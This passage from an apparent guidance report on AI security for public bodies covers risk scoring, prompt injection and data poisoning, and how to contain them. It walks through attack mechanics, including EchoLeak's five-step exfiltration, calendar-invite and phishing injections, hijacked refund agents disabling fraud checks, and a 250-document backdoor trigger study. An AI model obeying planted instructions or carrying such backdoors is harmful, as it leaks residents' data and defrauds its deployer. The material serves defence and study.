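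| ICT infrastructure, including AI models | Servers, networks, databases, backups, models | Compromised credentials, model inversion, model extraction, supply chain weaknesses |
| AI agents | Agents, connectors, the software that coordinates them | Manipulation through prompt injection or poisoned data, abuse, excessive agency |
| Operational processes | Service workflows, decision procedures, incident response | System prompt leakage, data poisoning |
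| Vendors | Cloud providers, outside software and services | Model inversion, model extraction, supply chain attacks |

NCSC-IE describes nine threat types. Prompt injection, data poisoning, supply chain attacks, excessive agency and unbounded consumption are familiar from the OWASP lists. In model poisoning, an attacker alters the model's parameters directly. Model inversion means querying a model to reconstruct sensitive data from its training set, and model extraction means querying it to build a copy. System prompt leakage exposes the standing instructions that the deployer wrote for the model.

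The table is useful for starting a discussion, but it is a poor risk register because a team that copied it would miss two risks. Unbounded consumption is one of the nine threats but is not listed against any of the six assets. Prompt injection is missing from the data row, even though the agency's account of EchoLeak describes a prompt injection that could steal private data from an office assistant.

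NCSC-IE also sorts risks by the stage at which they arise. Typical design problems are a missing threat model and unclear responsibilities. Development risks include insecure training environments and weak records of where data came from. Deployment risks include exposed interfaces and loose access controls. Maintenance risks include slow patching and a lack of AI-specific monitoring. At end of life, the risks include retired models and leftover logs that nobody has secured. A weakness from any stage can compromise the whole system, so a team that inherits a live system has to review the decisions made before launch.

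### A scenario with refund agents

NCSC-IE illustrates each stage with an invented scenario. The one for deployment closely resembles System C.

A public body uses AI agents to sort tax cases, apply rules and carry out follow-up actions across its filing systems. The agents rely on a commercial LLM in the cloud and on an orchestration platform, the software that coordinates them and connects them to other systems. A criminal exploits a vulnerability in the platform to take control of the agents and makes them bypass the fraud checks, switch off warning flags and trigger automatic refunds. Because the agents process so many filings, they issue many fraudulent refunds and also misclassify legitimate filings. The criminal also uses their connections to copy taxpayers' data. The government loses revenue and has to pay for audits and repairs. The investigation disrupts its operations, it faces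 legal action, and the taxpayers whose data he copied may be harmed.

The criminal gets in through an ordinary software flaw, without having to trick the model. Listing only the model and its developer in the inventory would therefore leave out the component that failed. The agents can also disable the fraud checks meant to catch their mistakes. For System C, the authority should record whether the agent's account can change the fraud rules as well as approve refunds.

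The scenario is plausible, but NCSC-IE does not estimate its likelihood. The real incidents presented with it include EchoLeak, the cryptocurrency-mining agent and malicious software packages aimed at developers, but none involves a public body's agent paying out money. The scenario is therefore much more useful for working out what an attack could do than for judging whether to expect one this year.

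### What twelve survey replies can support

The survey is the only part of the Irish assessment with numbers. NCSC-IE sent it to 77 people and received only 12 replies, from eight government departments and four agencies.

Nine of the 12 respondents, which NCSC-IE reports as three-quarters, said that their organisation had AI policies and some basic security controls. If the 12 were a random sample of a much larger group, the exact 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 95%. If the true share were at the lower end, nine or more positive answers out of 12 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, nine or fewer would be equally rare. NCSC-IE's summary says that "most organisations" have such policies and controls. This is true of the respondents, but the interval extends below one half, so the survey is not enough to show this for the Irish public sector.

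The 12 were not a random sample either, since they chose to reply. The share among all 77 people surveyed could be anywhere from 12%, if the 65 who did not reply would all have answered no, to 96%, if they would all have answered yes. People whose organisations already have an AI policy may be more willing to answer questions about it, which would make the reported figure too high.

Some answers are still useful as leads. Seven respondents planned to pilot new AI systems within a year, but only three planned new security controls. Five said their organisation had not implemented AI features embedded in existing software. They may be right, but this is worth checking given how such features arrive.

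Respondents' level of concern varied sharply by threat. NCSC-IE's chart appears to list the percentages for each threat in ascending order of concern. This reading fits the agency's statement that more than 90% of respondents were concerned about shadow AI, since the two highest figures in that row, 33% and 58%, together exceed 90%. On this reading, ten of the 12 respondents were very concerned about AI-generated malware or phishing, a single category in the survey. At most one was very concerned about prompt injection or jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules). At least nine were therefore very concerned about AI-generated malware or phishing but less concerned about prompt injection or jailbreaking. A gap this lopsided is unlikely to be due to chance even among 12 people, but it may not hold for those who did not respond.

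The respondents' answers may have been reasonable. AI-generated phishing can reach any organisation that uses email, whereas prompt injection mainly threatens organisations whose AI systems read outside text or have permissions an attacker could use. Half of the respondents' organisations offered cloud-based LLMs to only some of their users. But concern about prompt injection should rise as soon as an organisation installs something like System B, so a survey of current concerns is a poor guide to the risks of systems piloted next year.

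### Scoring the three systems

NCSC-IE tells organisations to assess their own risks but does not prescribe a scoring method. Many use a matrix in which they rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The fictional authority does the same, rating an event's likelihood at 1 if the chance in a given year is below 1%, 2 up to 5%, 3 up to 20%, 4 up to 50% and 5 above that. Impact is 1 for a loss below €1,000, and the threshold rises tenfold with each further score, so 5 means a loss of more than €1 million.

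A risk score has to refer to a specific event, because "System B is risky" could mean a leak, an outage or a wrong answer, each with its own likelihood and loss. The authority picks one event per system and writes down its best guess of the likelihood and the loss. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Event | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Assumed chance and loss | Expected yearly loss |
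|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a user gets the chatbot to give an absurd answer and publishes it | 5 | 1 | 5 | 90%, €500 | €450 |
| B: hidden instructions in an email make the assistant disclose other residents' records | 3 | 4 | 12 | 10%, €300,000 | €30,000 |
| C: an attacker takes over the agent and approves false refunds | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5%, €2 million | €10,000 |

Systems A and C both score 5 (5 × 1 and 1 × 5), but the expected yearly loss, the chance multiplied by the money, is about 22 times greater for C. The scores from 1 to 5 only rank events. On the authority's scale, an impact of 5 is at least a thousand times worse than an impact of 1, but multiplying the scores treats it as five times worse.

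The product can also put risks in the wrong order. Suppose the authority learns that the chance of an attack on C is closer to 2% a year. C's expected loss then rises to €40,000, more than B's. But its likelihood score rises only from 1 to 2, so its product is 10, still below B's 12. A manager working down the list by score would deal with B first.

Replacing the scores with money would fix the arithmetic, but the inputs would still be guesses. Nobody knows whether the chance of an attack on C is 0.5% or 2%, and which of the two systems ranks higher depends on the answer. Some harms are also hard to price. If System B reveals the new address of someone who has fled a violent partner, the cost to the authority is a bad measure of the harm to that person. Even an accurate expected loss would hide a difference that matters for resilience. The authority could cover €500 every year from its ordinary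 budget but might have to cut a service to cover a single loss of €2 million.

The authority can keep the matrix if it treats the product of likelihood and impact as a rough way to sort a long list. It should show the two scores separately, with the reason for each, and send any event with an impact of 5 to senior managers, however unlikely it seems. The inventory helps the team estimate likelihood because it records who can get text to the model and what else an attacker would have to break into. If the team cannot choose between two scores, it should write down both and check whether using one or the other changes the decision.

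### Who accepts the remaining risk

The authority should score each event again after it has chosen its controls. Suppose it restricts System B to the record of the resident who has written in. Hidden instructions could still arrive as often as before, but they would expose one record instead of thousands, unless the attacker posed as another resident. The likelihood score would stay at 3 and the impact score might fall from 4 to 2, giving a residual risk score of 6.

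Someone then has to accept or refuse the risk. In the NCSC-IE example of a department that builds its own chatbot, a steering group approves each step of the launch. The department's chief information officer chairs the group, which includes the head of ICT security, the data protection officer and the heads of the relevant units. The group also signs off a residual risk assessment when the department retires the system. A deployer would do better to record its acceptance of residual risk before launch as well, since the example has no explicit acceptance until retirement.

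The person who accepts the risk should be accountable for the service and have the authority to stop it. For System A this could be the head of the website. System B holds confidential records from a whole service, so a director should decide after taking advice from the data protection officer. System C could cause a loss that affects other services, so the chief executive or the board should decide. The security team can explain the risk but should not accept it for the service, and neither should a supplier, which will not have to answer to residents.

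A usable record of risk acceptance includes the event, the remaining scores, the reasons, the name of the person who decided and an expiry date. NCSC-IE has announced a workbook for recording decisions, risks and owners but lists it as "coming soon", so an ordinary spreadsheet will do until it is available.

### When to assess again

NCSC-IE wants a documented process for retesting an AI system after major patches, model updates and changes to its system prompt, and for retesting outside components on a regular schedule or when they change. A retest may show that the old risk scores still hold, but the authority needs a new assessment if the change alters whose text reaches the model, what the system can read or what it can do. For example, if System B gains permission to send its replies without staff involvement, the earlier acceptance of its risks no longer applies, even if the model and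 prompt are unchanged.

Events outside the organisation can also make an assessment out of date, even when no attacker is involved. NCSC-IE gives the example of Zillow, an American property company that used a model to price the homes it bought. Around 2021 the housing market changed faster than the model's historical data could reflect, and Zillow overpaid, lost roughly $300 million and closed the programme. A deployer can guard against this by giving every acceptance an expiry date and by reviewing a system early if its error rate changes or a similar system elsewhere has a serious incident.

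Retiring a system should also trigger an assessment. In another Irish scenario, spies break into a water-monitoring system that its operator is about to replace and tamper with it so that contamination goes undetected. The operator is now focused on the new system, but people still rely on the old one's readings. A system should therefore stay in the inventory, with a named owner, until someone has revoked its accounts and confirmed that the supplier has deleted its data.

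## Containing prompt injection

System B came top of the fictional authority's risk ranking because anyone who knows the housing team's email address can send text to a model that can open every housing record. Filters and better training make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but no developer can promise that a model will ignore an attacker's instructions. A deployer gets stronger protection by using ordinary code to limit what the system can do after it reads untrusted text, though these limits also prevent it from completing some useful tasks.

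### How outside text becomes an instruction

When a resident emails about a broken boiler, the software behind System B builds a prompt from the authority's standing instructions, the email and the resident's case record. It turns the prompt into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the standing instructions more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the calculation stops a sentence in the email from steering the output.

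An attacker could hide a request for another tenant's address in an email by writing it in white text on a white background. The housing officer would not see the request, but the model would receive it with the rest of the email. Whether the model complied would depend on its training, the attacker's wording and everything else in the prompt.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text sits in content that the model reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application for interview. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system, for example to make System A say something absurd.

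*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have nothing to gain by tricking an email assistant that has only their own access. The danger comes from people who email those users. However, a user may also introduce an attack by unknowingly pasting in text from an attacker's website.

### The NCSC's argument

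In December 2025, the UK's NCSC published an article by David C, one of its technical directors. He wrote it because he kept meeting security professionals who assumed that prompt injection was a new form of SQL injection and would have a similar fix.

SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website takes whatever a visitor types into a surname box and pastes it into a query. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the database may run it as a command. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which have a placeholder where the surname belongs. The structure of the command is settled before the surname is filled in, so the database treats whatever the visitor typed as a surname to look up, even if it looks like a command.

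The fix for SQL injection works because a database engine handles commands and values differently. David C argues that an LLM has no such distinction, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'". Filtering suspicious text, labelling outside text and training the model to rank instructions are all attempts to add one. He concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

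David C compares the model to a confused deputy, a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable" because he thinks this fix is impossible. A deployer should therefore assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and then reduce the chance and impact of an attack. If the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without an LLM.

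### Does the argument show that prevention is impossible?

The argument is stronger as a claim about guarantees than as a claim about all future models. A model that only predicts tokens could still, with enough training, learn to ignore embedded instructions almost every time. But nobody can inspect the model, as an engineer can inspect a database's parser, and confirm that outside text will never act as an instruction. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that neither prompting nor extra training reliably made models separate instructions from data. This evidence is experimental, so better models could produce a different result.

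The argument also does not show that a system built around an LLM must be insecure. For example, no prompt can make a chatbot pay someone if it has no means of making payments. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design can keep a whole system secure even when its model is vulnerable. David C largely agrees. He recommends deterministic safeguards, which are controls that ordinary code enforces without relying on a model's judgement, and refers readers to their design patterns paper.

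An attacker can probably always somewhat influence what a model writes after it reads the attacker's text. But the code around the model determines whether the attacker can cause a particular action, such as opening another tenant's record. A deployer can often settle this in advance.

### EchoLeak and the calendar invitation

EchoLeak, the 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is the best-known example of an indirect injection that crossed several safeguards. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct it from the account of Aim Labs, the researchers who found it. The data moved in five steps:

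1. The attacker emailed an employee. The instructions read like a routine business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection filter did not catch them.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and put both in the prompt.
3. The model wrote an answer that included a web address for an image, with private data inside the address. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed this format.
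4. The employee's app tried to load the image automatically, so nobody had to click.
5. The app accepted images only from approved sites. One approved Microsoft service would fetch outside addresses on request, and it carried the data to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs built a working demonstration and reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both published details in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that criminals had used the flaw. In the vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), an assessment by the US agency CISA dated 14 June lists exploitation as "none".

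Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. That overstates its novelty, since the only known use was a demonstration. Willison (2025), a software developer who helped to name prompt injection, described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. He calls the combination of private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three stops the attack.

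The link filter and the list of approved sites also show that safeguards written in ordinary code can fail. Code applies its rules consistently, but an attacker can get past them every time if the developers overlooked a format or approved a service that forwards requests. A short list of permitted actions is easier to check for such gaps than a long list of forbidden outputs.

A January 2026 case used a different channel to expose data: calendar events. *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports Miggo Security's finding that an attacker could hide instructions in the description of a calendar invitation. When the recipient asked Google's Gemini assistant an ordinary question about their schedule, the assistant read the invitation along with the other entries. It then wrote a summary of the user's private meetings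 into a new calendar event, which the attacker could see in many workplace calendars, and gave the user a harmless reply. The article describes a disclosure by researchers, not a theft, and Google has since fixed the flaw.

A filter for suspicious links would not have helped, because the data left through a normal calendar function. In System B, data could similarly leave through any place where the assistant can write and an outsider can read, including a case note that appears on a resident's online account.

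Real attackers have started to try indirect injection. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 7 October 2026 that Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and their AI assistants. Barracuda sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, and its finding is not evidence that the emails worked. But anyone who runs a public mailbox connected to a model should now expect to receive them.

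### Filters, marked text and better-trained models

The easiest defences to add try to stop the model from following instructions in hostile text, without changing the system's permissions. They fall into three groups.

Filters inspect a model's input or output. They can catch crude attacks, but an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, so David C warns against blocking known phrases. Many filters are themselves language models, which attackers can also mislead. Filters that score well in the laboratory may also do worse elsewhere. Narisetty and colleagues describe a detector, Attention Tracker, that scored perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of the attacks in another set.

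Marking shows the model which text came from outside. *AgentSys* (2026) describes Microsoft's version, spotlighting, in which the software puts delimiters around untrusted text or encodes it. System B could wrap each email in markers and carry a standing instruction never to follow commands between them. This adds little overhead and makes attacks harder. But the markers and the instruction are tokens in the same sequence as the email, so the protection still depends on the model behaving as intended.

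Developers can train a model to prioritise the deployer's instructions over the user's, and both over any instructions in a retrieved document. Narisetty and colleagues report that existing attacks still succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, an older model trained this way, about 68% of the time on one test set and 75% on another. All three kinds of defence appear to perform worse against adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to defeat a particular defence. In one study, such attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 published defences tested.

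*AgentSys* argues that models become more susceptible to injection as they get better at reasoning and following instructions. Tests of browser agents that Anthropic published in November 2025 suggest that developers can overcome this tendency. An adaptive attacker, given 100 attempts in each environment, succeeded in 13.8% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone and 8.0% against the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. New safeguards around the models cut these rates to 1.9% and 1.4%, a larger reduction than the change of model achieved.

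### What AI developers say about a cure

Anthropic wrote that a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to prompt injection.

OpenAI took a similar position a month later, when it described how it tests the agent in its Atlas browser. eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* reports that in one internal demonstration, a planted email caused the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the next version against such attacks, but still said that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser*. The company was optimistic that finding and fixing attacks quickly would keep reducing the risk. Both companies sell browser agents and would gain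 from announcing a solution, so their statements that they lack one are fairly credible.

By July 2026, prompt injection attacks were succeeding less often in tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

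This is real progress, but the data do not fully support the headline. Zero successes in 129 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at 95% confidence, even if the scenarios were a random sample of attacks. They were not, and Anthropic reported the result for its own product. The Gray Swan figure also shows that some attacks still work. A council should prefer a model with a low attack success rate, but it cannot use a rate measured on a browser agent to predict how System B will handle next year's emails.

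### Designs that limit what an injection can do

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that the model will sometimes follow injected instructions. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, so they propose six design patterns for agents with narrower tasks.

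| Pattern | What the software enforces | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Text in the request can cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan-then-execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the body of an email |
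| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text; another reads the text but has no tools | Corrupt the text that the second model returns |
| Code-then-execute | A model writes a complete program before any outside data arrives | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
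| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's words once it has turned them into a query | Affect the query itself |

The dual LLM pattern also needs ordinary software to keep extracted data from the planning model. The model that reads an email might extract a phone number, but an attacker could have replaced that number with instructions. The software therefore stores the result under a label such as VAR1. The planning model can output a command to call VAR1, and the software fills in the number when it runs the tool.

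All six patterns reduce flexibility. A chatbot that chooses from a list cannot handle a reasonable request its designers did not anticipate, and a fixed plan cannot adapt if a document shows that the task differs from what the user expected. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect email assistants to lose little flexibility, because they think the choice of actions should seldom depend on an email's content. Narisetty and colleagues disagree. They consider tasks such as "if this is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" common, and regard securing them as the deepest open problem in the field.

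System B is closer to the second description, because what a resident writes largely determines what the housing team must do. The design patterns paper works through ten hypothetical applications and does not measure completed tasks, so it does not show how much usefulness a real housing team would lose.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the most developed example of the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. Suppose a housing officer asks an assistant to find the boiler reference in an email and send it to the repairs contractor. A planning model sees only that request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, which in simplified form would be:

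```
email = read_email(selected_message)
reference = reader_model("Extract the boiler reference", email)
send_email("repairs@contractor.example", reference)
```

A special interpreter then runs the program. It stores the email as a value that the planning model never sees and passes it to a quarantined model, which extracts the reference but cannot use tools. A hidden instruction in the email cannot add a fourth line to the program, because the program is already written. As in a parameterised query, the software fixes the structure before it fills in the outside data. CaMeL enforces the boundary between instructions and data in the software around the model, because the model still has no such boundary internally.

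Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. The system can make only the sequences of tool calls that the plan allows, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. An email can affect which branch of an "if" statement runs, but it cannot create a new branch.

Control-flow integrity does not protect the values. An injection could replace the boiler reference with a false one. If the program also gave the quarantined model the resident's medical notes, the injection could make the model include them in the message. CaMeL therefore attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, and the interpreter copies them to anything derived from that value. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy could block the message because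 the contractor may not read medical notes. Someone has to write these policies, and a missing rule can let an attack through.

Narisetty and colleagues report the main results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases. With CaMeL, an agent completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% without a defence, or about one-twelfth fewer. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which raises running costs.

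The guarantee excludes several kinds of harm. CaMeL does not try to stop an injected document from producing a misleading summary, which could lead an officer to a bad decision. Its designers also demonstrated side channels, through which an outsider can infer private information from what a program does. For instance, if a program contacts a website only when a tenant is in arrears, the website's owner can learn about the arrears without receiving any file. CaMeL also trusts the user's words, so its labels will be wrong from the start if the user pastes an attacker's text into the request.

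Connecting several protected agents can make them vulnerable to prompt injection again. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one CaMeL agent coordinated two others, and asked it to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database reached the coordinating agent as untrusted data. That agent put the summary into its written request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's planning model then added an email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

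The researchers had not switched on any data policies, and a good policy might have blocked that email. The failure was also rare in their wider tests, where attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against agents individually protected by CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without it. Their revised version, which sends instructions and data between agents separately, reduced the rate to 0.0% but completed fewer tasks.

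CaMeL requires a deployer to rebuild its agent, which few councils could do. Progent is easier to add because it can check each tool call against privilege rules without changes to the agent. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small open model on a subset of AgentDojo. The average attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. In the office application, no attack succeeded even without Progent, yet adding it cut task completion from 56.3% to 28.5%. The team works for a company that builds similar tools, and its paper is not peer-reviewed. Task completion might fall less with a stronger model, but the result is a good reason to measure how many real tasks an agent still completes before buying such a product.

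### System B after it reads a stranger's email

David C recommends that when an LLM processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of a discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. The EchoLeak researchers similarly said that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*.

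For System B, this means that the assistant should have no more access than the resident whose email it is handling. The authority must first establish who wrote the email. An attacker can forge the sender's address, so the authority might consider a sender verified only if the message came through a signed-in account, and treat all other messages as coming from a stranger.

| Tool call | Verified resident | Unverified sender | Usefulness lost |
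|---|---|---|---|
| Open the sender's case record | Only the parts the resident may see | Blocked | Staff must look up unverified senders themselves |
| Read internal staff notes | Blocked | Blocked | Drafts omit background that an officer would consider |
| Open another household's record | Blocked | Blocked | No help with neighbour disputes, or with relatives who write for a tenant |
| Search the shared mailbox | Only the resident's own messages | Blocked | The assistant cannot notice that a whole block has reported the same leak |
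| Save a draft for staff | Allowed | Allowed, but only from the email itself | Unverified senders get little more than an acknowledgement |

The system keeps its permission to save drafts because residents can already put text in front of staff by sending an email. A draft could still contain a false claim, so officers have to check it against the record. An injection from a verified resident could reach only information that the resident was already entitled to see.

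The database has to enforce these limits, because an attacker could override a line in the prompt telling the model not to open other records. Ordinary code should identify the sender, then give the assistant a temporary credential that works for only that one record. It should also start processing each email with an empty prompt. Otherwise the previous resident's details may still be in the prompt, and an injection could make the assistant copy them into a draft without calling any tool.

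*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) provides formal support for dropping privileges early. It compares an agent with an imaginary version that follows the same plan but never obeys outside text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also learn from the imaginary version. Dongol proved, using software to check each step, that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. Removing those tools only after the agent has read both an untrusted email and a private record is too late, because an injection can act before then.

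The proof assumes that a trusted planner fixes the plan beforehand, that each injection causes a single tool call and that the attacker cannot learn anything from timing. It does not apply to an agent whose model chooses every step as it goes. It also does not measure usefulness. Dongol notes that a system that blocks every call would pass his test, and that an agent that loses its sending tool after reading an email can no longer reply.

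System B can still help with replies because staff send them. Dongol's analysis of approvals shows how staff control could fail if the authority later lets the assistant send messages itself. If an officer approves "the next email", an injected call can use that approval to send a different one. The officer should approve the exact text and recipient, and any change should cancel the approval. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that attackers can hide data in invisible characters, so software should remove them before the officer reads the draft.

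The rule is harder to apply when a record contains several people's words, such as a tenant's file that includes a complaint pasted from a neighbour's email. Applied strictly, the rule would leave the assistant with only the access that the tenant and the neighbour share, which is almost nothing. The authority might reasonably let the assistant read the tenant's record anyway, as long as the draft can go only to the tenant. The neighbour's text could then distort the draft but could not cause the assistant to send the tenant's data to the neighbour.

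Splitting the work between two models could also recover some of the lost usefulness. The first model, without tools, would read the email and choose from a fixed list of topics, such as repairs, rent or transfers. Ordinary code would reject any answer not on the list. The second model would never see the email and would draft a reply from the topic and the case record, using staff notes if an officer needed the background. An injection in the email could then do little more than make the first model choose the wrong topic. But the drafts would be more generic, because they would omit details such as a boiler that had failed twice this month unless the record mentioned them. The second model would also need protection from any outside text in that record.

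The authority can estimate the loss before choosing a design. Staff could count how many of 200 randomly chosen past emails needed more than the sender's own record. The share in this sample would usually be within seven percentage points of the true share. If only a few emails needed more, officers could handle those by hand. If most did, the authority would have to consider the split design or stop using System B for that mailbox.

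## Limiting data poisoning

Data poisoning corrupts a model during training, whereas prompt injection affects it while it handles a particular request. The effect of poisoning stays in the model after the corrupted data is gone. Security writers also use "data poisoning" for false documents that a RAG system retrieves and false entries in an agent's memory, although neither changes the model. A deployer usually controls its own documents and its agents' memory, so it can do a lot to protect both. It has almost no say over a commercial model's original training data, so it can only ask the developer for assurances and limit what a misbehaving model could do.

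### Where bad data can enter

A developer pre-trains a model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. The developer or a customer may then fine-tune the model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task. Some services also train on user feedback. After launch, bad data can still reach the prompt through retrieved documents or notes that an agent saved during earlier work.

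| Entry point | Who controls the data | What a deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | The developer, which collects text from sites where strangers can post | Ask how the developer screens its data; restrict what the model's output can trigger |
| Fine-tuning | Whoever assembles the examples: the deployer, a supplier or a contractor | Record who wrote each example; review samples; test the model before and after |
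| User feedback | Users supply it, and the deployer or supplier decides whether to train on it | Hold feedback for review; limit how much one user can contribute |
| RAG documents | Everyone who can write to the indexed sources | Index only approved sources; restrict who can edit them; delete bad pages |
| Agent memory | The agent, which often writes its notes from other people's text | Keep users' memories separate; record the source of each entry; set expiry dates |

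Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of users corrupting an AI system. Microsoft designed Tay to learn from conversations and released it on Twitter in March 2016. Users bombarded it with racist and abusive messages, it began to post similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Learning was not the whole cause, because some of the worst posts appeared after users told Tay to repeat their words.

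*AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British cyber agencies, recommends protecting user feedback as carefully as training data and retesting a model whenever new feedback goes into it. A council that buys a chatbot should ask whether the supplier trains on residents' ratings or staff corrections, because the people who provide them probably won't think of them as training data.

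Fine-tuning gives a deployer more control, but poisoned training examples can be hard to spot. In a test reported in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones, then screened the set with several anomaly detectors and an LLM judge. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which resembled ordinary examples on the same subject. Someone who read 150 examples at random would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but would still have had to recognise it. Because screening can miss poisoned examples, deployers have good reason to record who wrote each example. If a contributor turns out to be malicious, the team can then remove everything that person supplied and retrain the model.

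### Why a poisoned document needs a different remedy

Suppose an attacker steals a web editor's password and changes the bank details on a council tax page. System A, the fictional authority's public chatbot, retrieves the page and gives residents the attacker's account number, even though the model is working normally. Once the web team corrects the page and updates the search index, the next prompt will contain the right details. If the authority logs which passages went into each answer, it can also find and warn the residents who received the wrong number.

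A poisoned model is hard to repair. Training on a document makes small adjustments across the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Deleting the document afterwards leaves those adjustments in place, and no log connects a bad answer to the text that caused it. Repair therefore requires retraining the model or returning to a clean version, if one exists.

A team that chooses the wrong remedy could lose days. Replacing the model would not help while the page still contained the false bank details, and cleaning the index would not fix a fault in the model. The team can start by giving the same passage to an unrelated model. If both models produce the error, the passage is probably false. If only the original model does, the passage may contain a trigger for a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input. Removing the passage would stop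 the error in either case, so that test alone would not distinguish a false passage from a backdoor trigger.

An attacker may need only a few documents to affect a RAG system. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks, reports that the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with five malicious documents per target question. The attacker must still get those documents into the index, which is difficult if the source is a professionally edited website and easy if it is a shared mailbox. Defences against prompt injection, including CaMeL, may not help, because a poisoned document can give false information, such as a wrong account number, without containing any instruction. The main protection is therefore to control who can write to the index.

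Agent memory is also editable, but an error in it can spread. Suppose a stranger emails System B, the email assistant, claiming that a resident has a new email address, and the assistant saves the claim as a note. It may use the note months later, after the original email has left the prompt, and write further notes based on it. Staff who delete the first note will miss the others unless each entry records its source. Starting every email with an empty prompt would not help if the software then loads the poisoned memory into it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack of this kind from 2024, which planted backdoors through an agent's long-term memory or document store.

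### The 250-document study

The best-known evidence about poisoned pre-training comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch to test whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents to affect a larger model.

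Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents at random through the training data. For the two smaller models, they also tried half and double the usual amount of clean data. They trained three models for each combination, using different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

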